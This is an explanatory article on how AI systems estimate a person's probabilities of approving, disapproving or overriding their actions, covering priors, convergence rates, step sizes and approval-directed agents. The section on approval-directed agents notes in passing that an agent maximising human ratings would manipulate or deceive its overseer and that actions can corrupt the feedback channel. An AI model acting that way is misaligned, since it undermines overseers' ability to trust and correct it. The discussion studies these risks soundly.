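# Learning a Model of Human Approval, Disapproval and Override, and Whether It Converges

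## What is a human feedback profile, and what would it mean to learn it?

A human feedback profile is the set of probabilities that a particular person will approve, disapprove, override or stay silent when an AI system takes or proposes an action in a particular situation. A feedback model is the system's estimate of those probabilities, based on a record of the person's past responses. With a good feedback model, a system can predict which actions the person will let through and which will make her step in, and it can ask her only when it is unsure how she would respond.

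The term "human feedback profile" comes from robotics. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) simulates a delivery robot that has to cross roads and open doors on a university campus. The robot can work at four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, a human does the job for it. At the second, the robot must ask first, and the human approves or disapproves. At the third, the robot goes ahead while the human watches and either overrides it or gives no signal. At the highest, no human takes part. The feedback profile gives the probability of each signal for every combination of state, action and level. The robot uses these probabilities to plan, so it rates a route lower if the human will probably refuse to let it open a door along the way.

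Many people are now in that human's position because they use coding agents, programs that write and run code on a user's behalf. Some agents pause to ask the user before a risky step. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some of these prompts offer graded answers (allow, warn, require a further check, deny), and others let the user attach comments or changes to an approval. These responses could be used to build a feedback model, but they mostly go unused. *From Watching to Steering* (2026), a study of how people work with coding agents, found that current agents rarely learn from earlier interactions.

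Suppose a coding agent proposes to edit a configuration file, and the user's true profile for this proposal is 70% approve, 20% disapprove and 10% override. Silence has probability zero because the prompt waits until she answers. Approval and disapproval are judgements in which she marks the edit as good or bad without touching it. An override is an intervention in which she throws the edit out or takes over and writes the change herself. What happens after a disapproval depends on the system's rules. The delivery robot, for example, stays where it is.

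In symbols, the profile is P(response | situation, action, person), and the four probabilities add up to one for each combination of the three. The probabilities depend on all three, and the first thing to settle is how finely the system describes the situation. Basich and colleagues give the example of a closed door. A robot that records only "closed door" may see 50% approvals and 50% disapprovals and conclude that the human is answering at random. If it also records the door's size, it may find 100% approval for light doors and 100% disapproval for heavy ones. In their simulation of randomly chosen deliveries, a robot that could add such features to its description learned to choose the most cost-effective level of autonomy in nearly every state, while a robot with a fixed description improved by only a few percent.

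The same could be true of the configuration file. Suppose that 70% of the proposed edits touch development settings, which the user always approves, and 30% touch production settings, where she disapproves two-thirds of the time and takes over one-third of the time. Her overall profile is then exactly 70/20/10.

The person giving feedback also varies. Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein (2023), in *Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness*, criticise the earlier robot model (partly their own work) for treating the human as "a stationary black box oracle". In their model, the profile depends on which operator is responding and on that operator's state, such as being tired or busy. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, also condition feedback on the states of the interface and the agent. If they are right,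 70/20/10 describes this user's feedback at this prompt, and redesigning the prompt could change the numbers without changing her opinions.

### Rewards, preferences and demonstrations

Most research on learning from people has looked for something other than a feedback profile, such as a reward, which is a number that a learning system tries to accumulate. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the standard arrangement, in which a designer writes a function that rewards the agent for correct behaviour, and the agent searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. A feedback profile is a forecast, and a system need not maximise it. A profile also holds more information than a single number. If approval scores +1, silence 0, and disapproval or override −1,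 the user's profile averages 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.4. A second user who approves 40% of the time and ignores the rest also averages 0.4, although she never stops the agent.

People who turn feedback into reward must also decide what the feedback measures, and they have disagreed. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that TAMER, an early method, treats a person's feedback as the long-run value of the action, while the later COACH treats it as the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the agent would do on average. If feedback measures advantage, a person may disapprove of a passable edit once the agent has learned to write better ones. A feedback model only has to predict that disapproval, though it will have trouble if disapproval becomes more common as the agent improves. Basich, Svegliato and colleagues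 (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, explicitly separate predicting feedback from learning a reward. Their robot treats discrete signals as labelled data and computes a distribution from them. It does not learn a reward function or try to infer which policy the human believes to be correct.

Zhang and colleagues use "preference" for the judgement a person makes when she watches two behaviours and picks the better one. Her choice doesn't show whether she would accept either, since a user may prefer one edit to another and reject both.

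In a demonstration, the agent observes a person performing the task. This shows what she does when she is in charge, while the profile describes how she responds when the agent is in charge. An override is partly each, since the takeover is a response and whatever the user then types is a demonstration. Basich and colleagues separate the two in their robot, using one function for the probability that the human takes over and another for where she then takes the machine.

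### Three meanings of "true feedback"

Someone who asks whether a feedback model has learned a person's true feedback could mean any of three things.

The simplest meaning of a feedback profile is how often the person actually gives each response, including when she slips or is in a bad mood. For the configuration file, those frequencies are 70/20/10. Basich and colleagues use this meaning when they define the robot's competence by "the stationary distribution of feedback signals that the human authority follows".

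Another is her considered judgement, the answer she would give with time, attention and no misclicks. *Improving Competence via Iterative State Space Refinement* formalises something close to this as a "ground truth feedback function". The function assigns exactly one signal to each action in each situation, as described by the features the human herself uses. Her actual responses match it with at least some fixed probability. In the 2020 simulations, the human's signal was random 5% of the time. When approval and disapproval are the only options, half of those random signals match her considered judgement by chance, so 97.5% of the labels agree with it.

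Response frequencies alone are not enough to identify a user's considered judgement. The profile 70/20/10 fits the user who always approves development edits and never approves production edits, but it fits equally well a user whose considered answer is always "approve" and who responds otherwise by mistake 30% of the time. The agent should treat the careless user's refusals as noise, but doing the same with the careful user's would be a serious error, because her refusals protect the production settings.

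Finally, "true feedback" can mean what the person wants. Our user wants the service to keep running after the edit, but she can study an edit at length, approve it with a clear head, and later find that it has taken the service down. People can also refuse actions that would get them what they want. In the door example, the human refuses because he feels the door is too heavy for the robot to open without damaging itself. If he underrates the robot, his refusals keep him from getting the parcel he wants delivered, even though they are careful and steady and a feedback model could predict them perfectly.

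Basich and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the human understands the robot well enough to stop it from attempting what it cannot do. That may be reasonable for a trained operator with one robot, but it is much less so for a user who approves code she has skimmed. Metz and colleagues also note in a footnote that a true reward function might not exist when people judge by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences, as in matters of taste.

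### Some statistical vocabulary

An estimate is the learner's current guess at an unknown quantity, computed from data. It is easy to confuse with the data or with the truth. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which concerns agents that learn to avoid harmful side effects, uses *p*\* for the true distribution, which the human knows; *p* for the information that feedback has supplied so far; and *q* for the distribution the agent has learned from that information. If the user, whose true profile is 70/20/10, has answered twenty proposals with 15 approvals, 4 disapprovals and 1 override, the obvious estimate is 75/20/5.

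Convergence means that the estimate comes arbitrarily close to the true value as data accumulate. By itself, it does not guarantee that the estimate will be accurate after the first twenty responses.

A prior is the learner's belief before any data arrive. The simulated delivery robot starts from a uniform prior, which gives each of the four signals a probability of 25%. A prior often takes the form of pseudo-counts, imaginary past responses that the learner adds to the real ones.

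A profile is stationary if it stays the same while the system is learning it. A user who inspects every edit in her first week and approves them all without looking in her fifth does not have a stationary profile.

Coverage means that every situation and action that matters keeps receiving feedback. The 2020 simulations include a case without coverage, in which the robot repeated one fixed delivery. It used only one crosswalk, so it never discovered which crosswalk features the human cared about.

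A quantity is identifiable if only one value of it fits unlimited data. With coverage and stationarity, the response frequencies are identifiable, but the considered judgement can't be identified from pooled frequencies alone, because the careless user and the careful one produce the same record however long the learner observes them. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly report that it is generally impossible to identify a person's reward function robustly from demonstrations.

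### Approval-directed agents

In AI safety, the idea of steering a system by predicted human responses owes much to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014. His agent, Arthur, has a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the terms used above, Arthur aims at Hugh's considered judgement.

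Christiano contrasted this with goal-directed agents, which choose actions for their outcomes. An agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the fault from its user. Christiano hoped that an approval-directed agent with a slightly wrong model of Hugh would merely do things Hugh finds poor, and that Hugh would notice and fix the fault. This approach limits performance, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to him and he expects Hugh to agree.

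*Act-Based Approval-Directed Agents, for IDA Skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026) explains why it matters that Arthur works from a prediction. An agent that maximises the output of a human evaluation will manipulate or deceive the human to get a high score. An approval-directed agent submits each plan to the judgement of the human as he is now, and he disapproves of plans to brainwash him. But no person could judge every plan. Byrnes reckons that useful work would take billions or trillions of plan evaluations, so the agent needs a learned substitute for the overseer, which is effectively a feedback model. He asks what happens when this substitute diverges from the ground truth.

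Christiano did not expect prediction to be the hard part. He argued that even a fairly weak reasoner can learn that Hugh tends to disapprove of actions that take control away from him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI alignment, objected, according to Christiano's account on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He thought a system that predicts humans might learn a generalisation such as "the human approves actions that maximise expected utility", with some subtly wrong notion of utility, and go on to kill its users. The main question is whether a model that fits the recorded responses also predicts the unrecorded ones correctly, and neither argument settles that in general.

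Later methods still use approval but change how it enters training. An ordinary reinforcement learner receives feedback on the action it takes, so an action that corrupts the feedback channel also corrupts the feedback on that action. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) proposes that the agent choose the action it requests feedback on independently of the action it takes. In MONA, a training method that David Lindner discussed on the podcast AXRP (2025), the agent receives one reward at each step for immediate results and another for how sensible humans judge the action to be in the long term.

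An accurate forecast of approval can still mislead an agent if the ratings ignore the stakes. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, while Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. These ratings give driving onto a bridge that collapses the same score as taking a needless detour.

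Forecast errors matter more than their average size suggests, because an agent that takes the highest-rated action tends to select overestimates. Suppose the coding agent can choose among 100 edits, each with a true approval rate of 70%, and has 20 recorded responses to each. The chance that at least one edit shows 19 or 20 approvals is about 54%. If one does, the agent will pick such an edit and expect an approval rate of at least 95%, although the true rate is still 70%.

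## How do counts of responses become an estimate, and when does it converge?

Twenty recorded responses per edit were too few to rule out an edit looking good by chance. We can calculate exactly how many are enough in the simplest case, which has one person, a few situations that the agent can tell apart, responses that don't influence one another, and a feedback profile that never changes. As before, the coding agent's user must answer every prompt, so there are three possible responses.

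### From counts to probabilities

Say she has answered 20 such prompts with 13 approvals, 5 disapprovals and 2 overrides. The raw-frequency estimate divides each count by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.65 for approval, 0.25 for disapproval and 0.10 for override. Statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate because no other set of probabilities makes this record more likely.

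The alternative is to add pseudo-counts first. With one imaginary response of each kind, the record becomes 14, 6 and 3 out of 23, and the estimate becomes 0.61/0.26/0.13. In general, if there are K possible responses, n real responses of which nᵢ are of kind i, and γ pseudo-counts for each kind, then

estimated probability of response i = (nᵢ + γ) / (n + Kγ).

This is the Laplace estimator when γ = 1 and the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator when γ = ½. The Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator gives 0.63/0.26/0.12 for the same record.

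The formula has a Bayesian interpretation. A Dirichlet distribution is a probability distribution over profiles, which are the possible ways of dividing 100% among the three responses. Its three parameters behave like counts. Setting them all to 1 makes every profile equally plausible, and each new response adds 1 to the matching parameter. After the 20 responses, the parameters are 14, 6 and 3, and the mean of the distribution is 0.61/0.26/0.13.

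The distribution also shows how uncertain the estimate is. For overrides, 95% of the probability lies between 3% and 29%. An agent that stores only "13%" loses that range, which is arguably more useful than the estimate itself after 20 responses.

The Dirichlet estimate is a weighted average of the raw frequency and the starting guess of one third each. After 20 responses, the raw frequency has 20/23 of the weight, or 87%. After 2,000 responses in the same proportions, the Dirichlet estimate of the override rate differs from the raw frequency by less than 0.04 of a percentage point. Pseudo-counts therefore don't change the limit, but they can matter a great deal before the agent reaches it, as the next section explains.

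### The law of large numbers

If the responses are independent draws from one fixed profile, the frequency of each response converges almost surely (with probability one) to its true probability as the record grows. This is the strong law of large numbers. "Independent" means that, once the agent knows the situation, the user's last answer doesn't help it predict her next one. The law applies separately to each combination of situation and action, so each combination has to keep coming up for its estimates to converge.

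The law of large numbers does not require strict independence. If a bad mood affects a user's answers one morning but passes by the next day, the frequencies still converge to the right values, only more slowly. Lasting dependence can prevent this. If a user answers the first prompt and then repeats that answer forever, her approval frequency will be 0 or 1, even if she had a 70% chance of approving the first prompt.

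### How many responses it takes

The law sets no deadline. For that, the standard tool is the standard error of a frequency, √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true probability. In a large sample the estimate falls within 1.96 standard errors of the truth about 95% of the time. To pin a 10% override rate to within 2 percentage points, the agent therefore needs

n = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 864 responses.

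Halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number, to about 3,457.

These are responses to one kind of proposal. An agent that distinguishes 50 kinds, each with a 10% override rate, needs about 43,000 responses to reach the same precision for every kind. Describing situations in finer detail therefore requires more responses. In the earlier example, 30% of the configuration edits touched production settings, where the user took over one time in three. Of 864 responses, only about 259 would concern production, enough to estimate that override rate to within about 6 percentage points.

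Correlation between responses increases the required number further. Suppose the user answers prompts in batches of ten and her answers within a batch have a correlation of 0.2. Each response then adds less new information, and the usual correction multiplies the required number by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, raising it from 864 to about 2,420.

Rare responses are even harder to estimate. If the user has answered 100 prompts without an override, the observed rate is zero, but a true rate of 3% would produce the same result about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). After n responses without an override, the 95% upper limit on the override rate is roughly 3/n. Lowering that limit to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 responses without an override, and even that rate may be too high for an action that could delete a database.

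### When a response has not happened yet

An estimate of zero causes a particular problem when people score forecasts by Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL divergence), a common measure of how far an estimated distribution q is from the true distribution p:

KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, and it is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It equals the average extra penalty a forecaster incurs by using q instead of p, when the penalty for each response is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster assigned to it.

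If q gives probability zero to a response that can occur, the corresponding term is infinite. *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* (2025) concludes that the raw frequency is generally inadequate by this measure because it tends to understate uncertainty. *Concentration Bounds for Discrete Distribution Estimation in KL Divergence* (2023) explains that the standard remedy is to add a constant to every count, which moves the estimate towards equal probabilities.

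Adding pseudo-counts doesn't always improve the estimate. If the user's true profile is 70/20/10, the record of 13, 5 and 2 gives a KL error of 0.007 for the raw frequencies and 0.018 for the Laplace estimate, which adds one pseudo-count to each response type. But with this profile, 20 responses will contain no override about 12% of the time. With a record of 15, 5 and 0, the raw frequencies would have infinite error and the Laplace estimate an error of 0.035.

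The chance of a record without overrides shrinks as the record grows, but it never reaches zero. The *expected* KL error of the raw frequency is therefore infinite at every sample size, even though the estimate converges almost surely. The Laplace estimator has finite expected error, and *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (2025) cites a result that this error is within a factor of two of the best rate any estimator can guarantee across all true distributions.

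The infinite error from forecasting 0% depends on the choice of measure. If error is measured as the difference between probabilities, forecasting 0% for something that happens 10% of the time is off by ten percentage points, which is bad but finite. A better reason to avoid zeros is how agents use the forecast. An agent that multiplies the probability of an override by the loss it would cause gets zero, however large the loss, and so makes no allowance for being stopped.

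### A convergence theorem for a learner that counts

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) proves that a learner of this kind converges and derives the rate. In the paper's model, an agent repeatedly chooses between a task action, which completes its job (such as sending a document), and a conduct action, which follows a rule (such as withholding the document). Many copies of the agent face the same situation at once. Humans reward one of the two actions, the copies that took it multiply, and the others disappear.

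Each round begins with a situation drawn at random from a finite list. A second draw then determines which action humans reward, with probabilities that depend on the situation. Brennan and colleagues assume that these draws are independent across rounds, that their probabilities never change, and that, given the situation, the rewarded action doesn't depend on what the copies do.

For each situation the learner keeps two numbers: n, how often the situation has arisen, and k, how often humans then rewarded the task action. It takes the task action with probability

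(α + k) / (α + β + n),

where α and β are pseudo-counts. This is the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet estimate, and its prior goes by the name of a Beta distribution. Their Proposition 4 states that in every situation this probability converges almost surely to the true reward frequency. The proof applies the strong law to the rounds in which the situation arises. There are infinitely many of them, because every situation on the list has a positive chance of being drawn.

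The second half of the proposition gives the speed of convergence. Brennan and colleagues measure the learner's shortfall by its regret, which in their model equals the KL divergence between the true reward frequencies and the learner's, averaged over situations and weighted by how often each arises. After t rounds the expected regret is approximately c/t. Each situation in which humans sometimes reward one action and sometimes the other adds ½ to the constant c. Each situation in which they never reward the task adds α, and each in which they always reward it adds β.

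The ½ comes from the KL divergence, which is roughly the squared error divided by 2p(1−p) when the estimate is close to the truth. The expected squared error after n observations is roughly p(1−p)/n, so p(1−p) cancels, leaving 1/(2n) for any p. A situation that arises in a fraction π of the rounds has about πt observations after t rounds, so its regret is about 1/(2πt). The average weights this regret by π, so each situation contributes about 1/(2t), however common or rare it is.

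The amount of data needed to learn the model depends on how many situations there are. The estimates can also be accurate on average but poor for a rare situation. A situation that arises once in a thousand rounds supplies only about 20 observations in 20,000 rounds.

Brennan and colleagues also simulated the learner in 144 equally likely situations, which differed in the value of the task and the seriousness of the rule. In 84 of them humans sometimes rewarded each action, and in the other 60 they never rewarded the task. With one pseudo-count for each action, c is 84/2 + 60 = 102, so the formula predicts a regret of 0.0051 after 20,000 rounds. The average regret in the simulation was 0.005. By then each situation had come up about 139 times.

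The comparison policy used two fixed weights, one for the task and one for the rule, set to the best values for this environment. Its regret stayed at 0.074. The counting learner did better than this policy after about 1,260 rounds, or about nine encounters with each situation.

The agreement with c/t checks the mathematics but isn't evidence about people, since the simulated humans obeyed every assumption. The comparison also favours counting, because no choice of the fixed policy's two weights can reproduce an environment in which humans stop rewarding the task once the rule is serious enough. Adding a third parameter reduced the fixed policy's regret to 0.055. In one simulated run, the counting learner still took the task action more often than the fixed policy did in 20 of the 60 situations where humans never rewarded the task, because the learner's pseudo-counts had not yet faded.

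The model describes which of two actions humans reward, not a person who approves, disapproves or overrides. This affects what the learner can observe. In each round of the model, every copy learns which action humans would have rewarded, even if it took the other one. By contrast, when the user rejects an edit, the coding agent learns nothing about which edit she would have accepted.

In an appendix, Brennan and colleagues extend the learner to any number of actions with a Dirichlet prior. The same calculation holds for three kinds of response, provided the responses are independent and the profile is fixed. If every kind of response the agent allows for can occur, the expected KL error after n responses is about (K − 1)/(2n) for K kinds, or 1/n for three kinds. If the agent also keeps one pseudo-count for silence, which the prompt rules out, the error roughly doubles to 2/n.

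One guarantee about forecasting holds even if the responses are not independent and follow no fixed profile. If the learner starts with one pseudo-count for each of two outcomes, its total logarithmic penalty over any sequence of n responses is at most log(n + 1) above that of the best single forecast chosen in hindsight. Over 100 responses, the difference is at most about 4.6 nats, or less than 0.05 per response. This does not imply that the estimate converges, because without a fixed profile there may be nothing for it to converge to.

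### Constant steps

Plenty of systems don't keep counts. They store a running estimate and move it a little after each response:

new estimate = old estimate + η × (y − old estimate).

For the override rate, y is 1 if the user overrides and 0 if she doesn't, and η is the step size. Counting follows the same formula, but with a step that shrinks as responses accumulate. The raw frequency uses a step of 1/n for the nth response, and the Dirichlet estimate with three pseudo-counts in total uses 1/(n + 3).

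With a constant step size η, the influence of old responses fades geometrically. A smoothing factor of 0.9 keeps 90% of the old estimate at each update, so η = 0.1. The variance of the estimate then settles at p(1−p) × η/(2−η) = p(1−p)/19. The estimate is therefore only as precise as a raw frequency computed from 19 observations, however many responses arrive. For a 10% override rate, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. A single override raises it from 10% to 19%, and it takes about six responses without an override to return to 10%.

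Brennan and colleagues make the same point about their own constant-step learner, which "keeps moving up and down instead of converging". They found something similar in small neural networks trained to predict which action humans would reward. A network trained only on the newest observation had a regret of 0.13, which did not fall with experience. An otherwise identical network that also trained on its stored history reached 0.001. Constant steps do have an advantage when the person's profile changes, which a later section covers.

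In 1951 the statisticians Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro worked out when updates of this kind converge despite noisy data. For step sizes a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, their conditions are

Σ aₙ = ∞ and Σ aₙ² < ∞.

The first condition keeps the steps large enough in total to move the estimate from any starting point to the true value. The second makes them shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. Steps of 1/n satisfy both conditions, but a constant step fails the second.

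Steps can also shrink too fast. With steps of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the initial error remains on average, no matter how much data the agent gets. An agent that began with an override estimate of 33% for a user whose true rate is 10% would end up near 22% on average.

The second condition is stricter than necessary for a problem as simple as estimating a frequency. The expected squared error will go to zero for any steps that shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit, but not for a constant step.

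### Testing a convergence claim

*NPO* (Gaikwad and Doke, 2025) claims convergence for a deployed system that learns from likes and overrides. The system recommends repairs in large data-centre networks, such as taking a degraded link out of service. It stores one score between 0 and 1 for each scenario and recommends the repair if the score exceeds a threshold. A "like" from the operator moves the score towards 1, and an override moves it towards 0. A neutral response moves it towards 0.5, and a skipped recommendation moves it towards a value between 0.2 and 0.4. The update rule is the one given above, with step size η.

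The theorem assumes that feedback arrives at every step, that the operators' underlying preference is fixed, that noise is bounded and averages to zero, and that the learning rate "is fixed or decays slowly". It concludes that the score converges to the average label and that the loss, the distance between each new label and the score, goes to zero. Gaikwad and Doke describe this as a standard Robbins–Monro setup.

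With a fixed learning rate, the score doesn't converge. If operators like a recommendation 90% of the time and override it otherwise, a score with η = 0.1 will average 0.9 in the long run but keep fluctuating by about 0.07. The score does converge if the rate decays slowly to zero, but the theorem doesn't require the rate to decay to zero. A rate that fell gradually to 0.05 and stayed there would meet the stated assumption, yet the score would keep fluctuating.

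The claim about the loss fails for any learning rate, unless the operators eventually always respond in the same way. Suppose the label is 1 nine times in ten and the score has reached exactly 0.9. The loss is 0.1 when the label is 1 and 0.9 when it is 0, so the average loss is 0.18. A score of 1 would be wrong, but its average loss is only 0.1. Minimising this loss would therefore move the score away from 0.9, the value it approaches according to the theorem.

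The main text of *NPO* defines the loss differently, as 1 for an override, 0.5 for a neutral response and 0 for a like, regardless of the score. That loss can fall if the system stops recommending repairs that operators override. In the simulations, which used synthetic operators, it fell when overrides triggered retraining. Dropping those repairs would improve the service, but the loss then falls because people see different recommendations, which doesn't show that the scores have converged.

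The deployment data can't show whether the estimate converges either. Operators overrode the system 16 times in 12 months, less than 1% of its recommendations. Even the yearly total is imprecise, since a count of 16 is compatible with a long-run average of about 9 to 26 a year. Gaikwad and Doke designed the scores to scale to thousands of scenarios, and 16 overrides can have involved at most 16 of them.

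A single score also discards most of the feedback profile. A score of 0.5 could come from operators who are always neutral or from operators who like half the recommendations and override the rest. Keeping a separate count of each response for each scenario would fix both this and the step-size problem.

### What the result depends on

Two further assumptions concern what the agent observes. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) presents the original version of the delivery robot. Humans can override this robot only when it acts under supervision, so if it always asks first, it never collects data on overrides, and its estimate for supervised operation may stay at a default value. The robot can try a new level of autonomy to get the data, but if its current rules forbid that level, it must first get a human's permission. This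 precaution is sensible, but a cautious human can keep the estimate from ever converging by refusing.

The other assumption is that the robot describes situations in enough detail. In their follow-up paper, Basich and colleagues point out that they had earlier proved that the robot eventually chooses the most cost-effective level of autonomy, but had not shown how good that level is. A robot that can't tell light doors from heavy ones may converge to a 50% approval rate and keep asking for help with both.

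| Assumption | In the configuration-file example | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent responses | The user's last answer doesn't help predict her next one | Convergence slows down; if one answer fixes all later ones, it fails |
| Fixed profile | She would answer the same prompt with the same probabilities six months from now | The counts average over old and new behaviour and may describe neither |
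| Coverage | Prompts of every relevant kind keep coming | The estimate for a missing kind stays at its default or stops improving |
| Complete record | The agent logs every response, whichever it is | The counts converge to the frequencies among logged responses |
| Adequate description of the situation | The agent can tell development settings from production settings | The counts converge to a blend that may fit neither |
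| Suitable step sizes | The agent keeps counts, or its steps shrink to zero while their sum grows without limit | Constant steps keep the estimate fluctuating; steps that shrink too fast leave it short of the truth |
| A positive pseudo-count for every possible response | The agent starts with one imaginary override | The estimate still converges, but its KL error is infinite until every possible response has occurred |

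## What do default estimates do to learning?

The pseudo-counts that keep a feedback model from forecasting 0% also determine its default estimate, the forecast for an action that has received no feedback yet. For simplicity, suppose the coding agent counts both disapprovals and overrides as refusals. Its prior is then a Beta distribution with *a* imaginary approvals and *b* imaginary refusals, written Beta(*a*, *b*), and its default estimate is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

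No default is neutral. Beta(1,1) puts approval at 50%, one pseudo-count each for approval, disapproval and override puts it at 33%, and the delivery robot's uniform prior over four signals puts it at 25%. These differences come from how many kinds of response the designer listed, not from anything about the user. Yet an agent that proposes only edits with an estimated approval of at least 50% would propose edits under Beta(1,1) and none under the other two.

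### Weak and strong priors

The priors Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both start with approval at 50%, but evidence shifts the first much faster. After 20 disapprovals in a row, Beta(1,1) puts approval at 1/22, or 4.5%, while Beta(50,50) still puts it at 50/120, or 42%. Reaching 5% takes 18 straight disapprovals with the weaker prior, Beta(1,1), and 900 with Beta(50,50).

After n responses, the prior's share of the estimate is (a + b)/(a + b + n), which shrinks toward zero as n grows, but more slowly when a + b is large. A strong prior helps if it is roughly right. If the user's true approval rate is 50%, the estimate after 20 responses has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points with Beta(50,50) and about 10 with Beta(1,1). If her true rate is 70%, the average estimate after 20 responses is 53% with Beta(50,50) and 68% with Beta(1,1). A designer who chooses a prior with 100 pseudo-counts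 is in effect claiming to know as much about this user as 100 of her answers would reveal.

The prior keeps its full influence in situations that never come up. In the simulation by Brennan and colleagues, the counting learner eventually took the task action about 0.7% of the time in familiar situations where humans never rewarded it. In a new situation with the same rule but a more valuable task, it reverted to its prior mean, which was 50% under Beta(1,1) and 20% under Beta(1,4).

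A learner can avoid this by using what it has observed in similar situations. Proposition 5 of the same paper covers learners whose estimate for any situation is a weighted average of the prior mean and the frequencies observed in other situations. The estimate always lies between the lowest and highest of those numbers, and two situations with the same weights get the same estimate. That range can be wide. If the coding agent has seen the user approve every development edit and refuse every production edit, its estimate for a first edit to a staging server can fall almost anywhere between 0 and 100%, depending on which of the two it treats as more similar.

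### Priors of exactly zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicted the data, so a hypothesis with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the data are. One of the proofs in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses the same fact, that once a hypothesis's probability reaches zero, it stays there.

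Suppose a designer gives even odds that the user approves production edits 10% or 40% of the time, and rules out any other rate. The user's true rate is 70%. After 14 approvals in 20 responses, the agent will be practically certain that the rate is 40%, and no further data can move its estimate to 70%. By contrast, an override rate of 0% estimated from raw frequency rises above 0% after the first override.

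The problem gets worse when the agent's own actions determine what it observes. Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, analyse agents whose prior can rule out the truth and everything near it. Such an agent can settle on an action only if that action looks best under the permitted hypotheses that most closely fit the data it produces. If several actions meet this condition, the agent's starting beliefs can determine which one it settles on.

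Sometimes a designer wants an estimate of exactly zero, for example to stop an agent from ever deleting a database. Proposition 7 of Brennan and colleagues compares such a prohibition with strong priors when humans never reward the task. Their learner takes the task action with a probability equal to its estimate, so any positive estimate produces occasional violations. Over 139 encounters, a Beta(1,1) learner commits 4.5 violations on average. With 10,000 pseudo-counts against the task, the average falls to 0.014. But with any finite number of pseudo-counts, the expected total grows with the logarithm of the number of encounters, so a violation eventually becomes almost certain.

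A prior that gives 99% probability to the hypothesis that humans never reward the task, and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all reward rates, does better. The expected number of violations then stays at about 0.01 however long the agent runs. A single reward rules out the "never" hypothesis, and from then on the agent learns as if it had started from Beta(1,1). This comes close to a prohibition while leaving room for correction, but the risk adds up in a large deployment. With 100 copies running, the chance that none of them commits a violation in 139 encounters is only 37%.

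An agent that acts only when estimated approval exceeds one half wouldn't commit these violations, because it doesn't randomise. But a coding agent that follows this rule, unlike the learner in this model, gets no feedback on actions it doesn't propose, so experience can't correct a default that is too strict.

### How an agent locks itself out of a good action

Suppose the coding agent keeps proposing a certain kind of edit until its estimate of the user's approval rate falls below 50%, then stops for good. The user approves such edits 70% of the time, so the agent should keep proposing them. How likely is it to stop?

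The lead is the number of approvals minus the number of refusals, counting the imaginary ones. The estimate is at least one half exactly when the lead is zero or more. Under Beta(1,1) the lead starts at 0. Each response raises it by one with probability 0.7 or lowers it by one with probability 0.3, and the agent drops the edit when the lead reaches −1. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler with favourable odds can still go broke early and have to stop playing.

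Let x be the probability that the lead ever falls one step below its present value. Either the next response is a refusal, or it is an approval and the lead must then fall two steps, each with probability x. Therefore

x = 0.3 + 0.7x².

The solutions are 1 and 3/7. If x were 1, the lead would be certain to fall by any number of steps, but by the law of large numbers, it rises by an average of 0.4 per response in the long run. So x = 3/7, and the agent has a 43% chance of abandoning an edit that the user likes 70% of the time.

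Under Beta(4,1) the lead starts at 3 and has to fall four steps, which happens with probability (3/7)⁴, or 3.4%. In general, for a true approval rate p above one half and a starting lead L of zero or more, the probability is ((1 − p)/p)^(L+1).

| Prior | Default estimate | Chance of dropping an edit approved 70% of the time | Chance of dropping an edit approved 90% of the time | Average proposals before dropping an edit approved 20% of the time |
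|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 50% | 43% | 11% | 1.7 |
| Beta(50,50) | 50% | 43% | 11% | 1.7 |
| Beta(2,1) | 67% | 18% | 1.2% | 3.3 |
| Beta(4,1) | 80% | 3.4% | 0.02% | 6.7 |
| Beta(9,1) | 90% | 0.05% | under 0.001% | 15 |

In the Beta(50,50) row, a single refusal lowers the estimate only from 50% to 49.5%, but that is below the threshold, and the agent never gets the responses that would raise it again. A prior protects a good edit by starting with more approvals than refusals, and 100 evenly divided pseudo-counts don't provide that lead.

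Under Beta(1,1), 70% of the lock-outs follow the first response. The estimate then stays at 33% however long the agent runs, or somewhere between 33% and 50% if the lock-out comes later. An agent with 50 kinds of edit, all approved 70% of the time, would drop about 21 of them. Its estimates for the other 29 would converge to 70%, so its average estimate across all 50 would end up near 55%.

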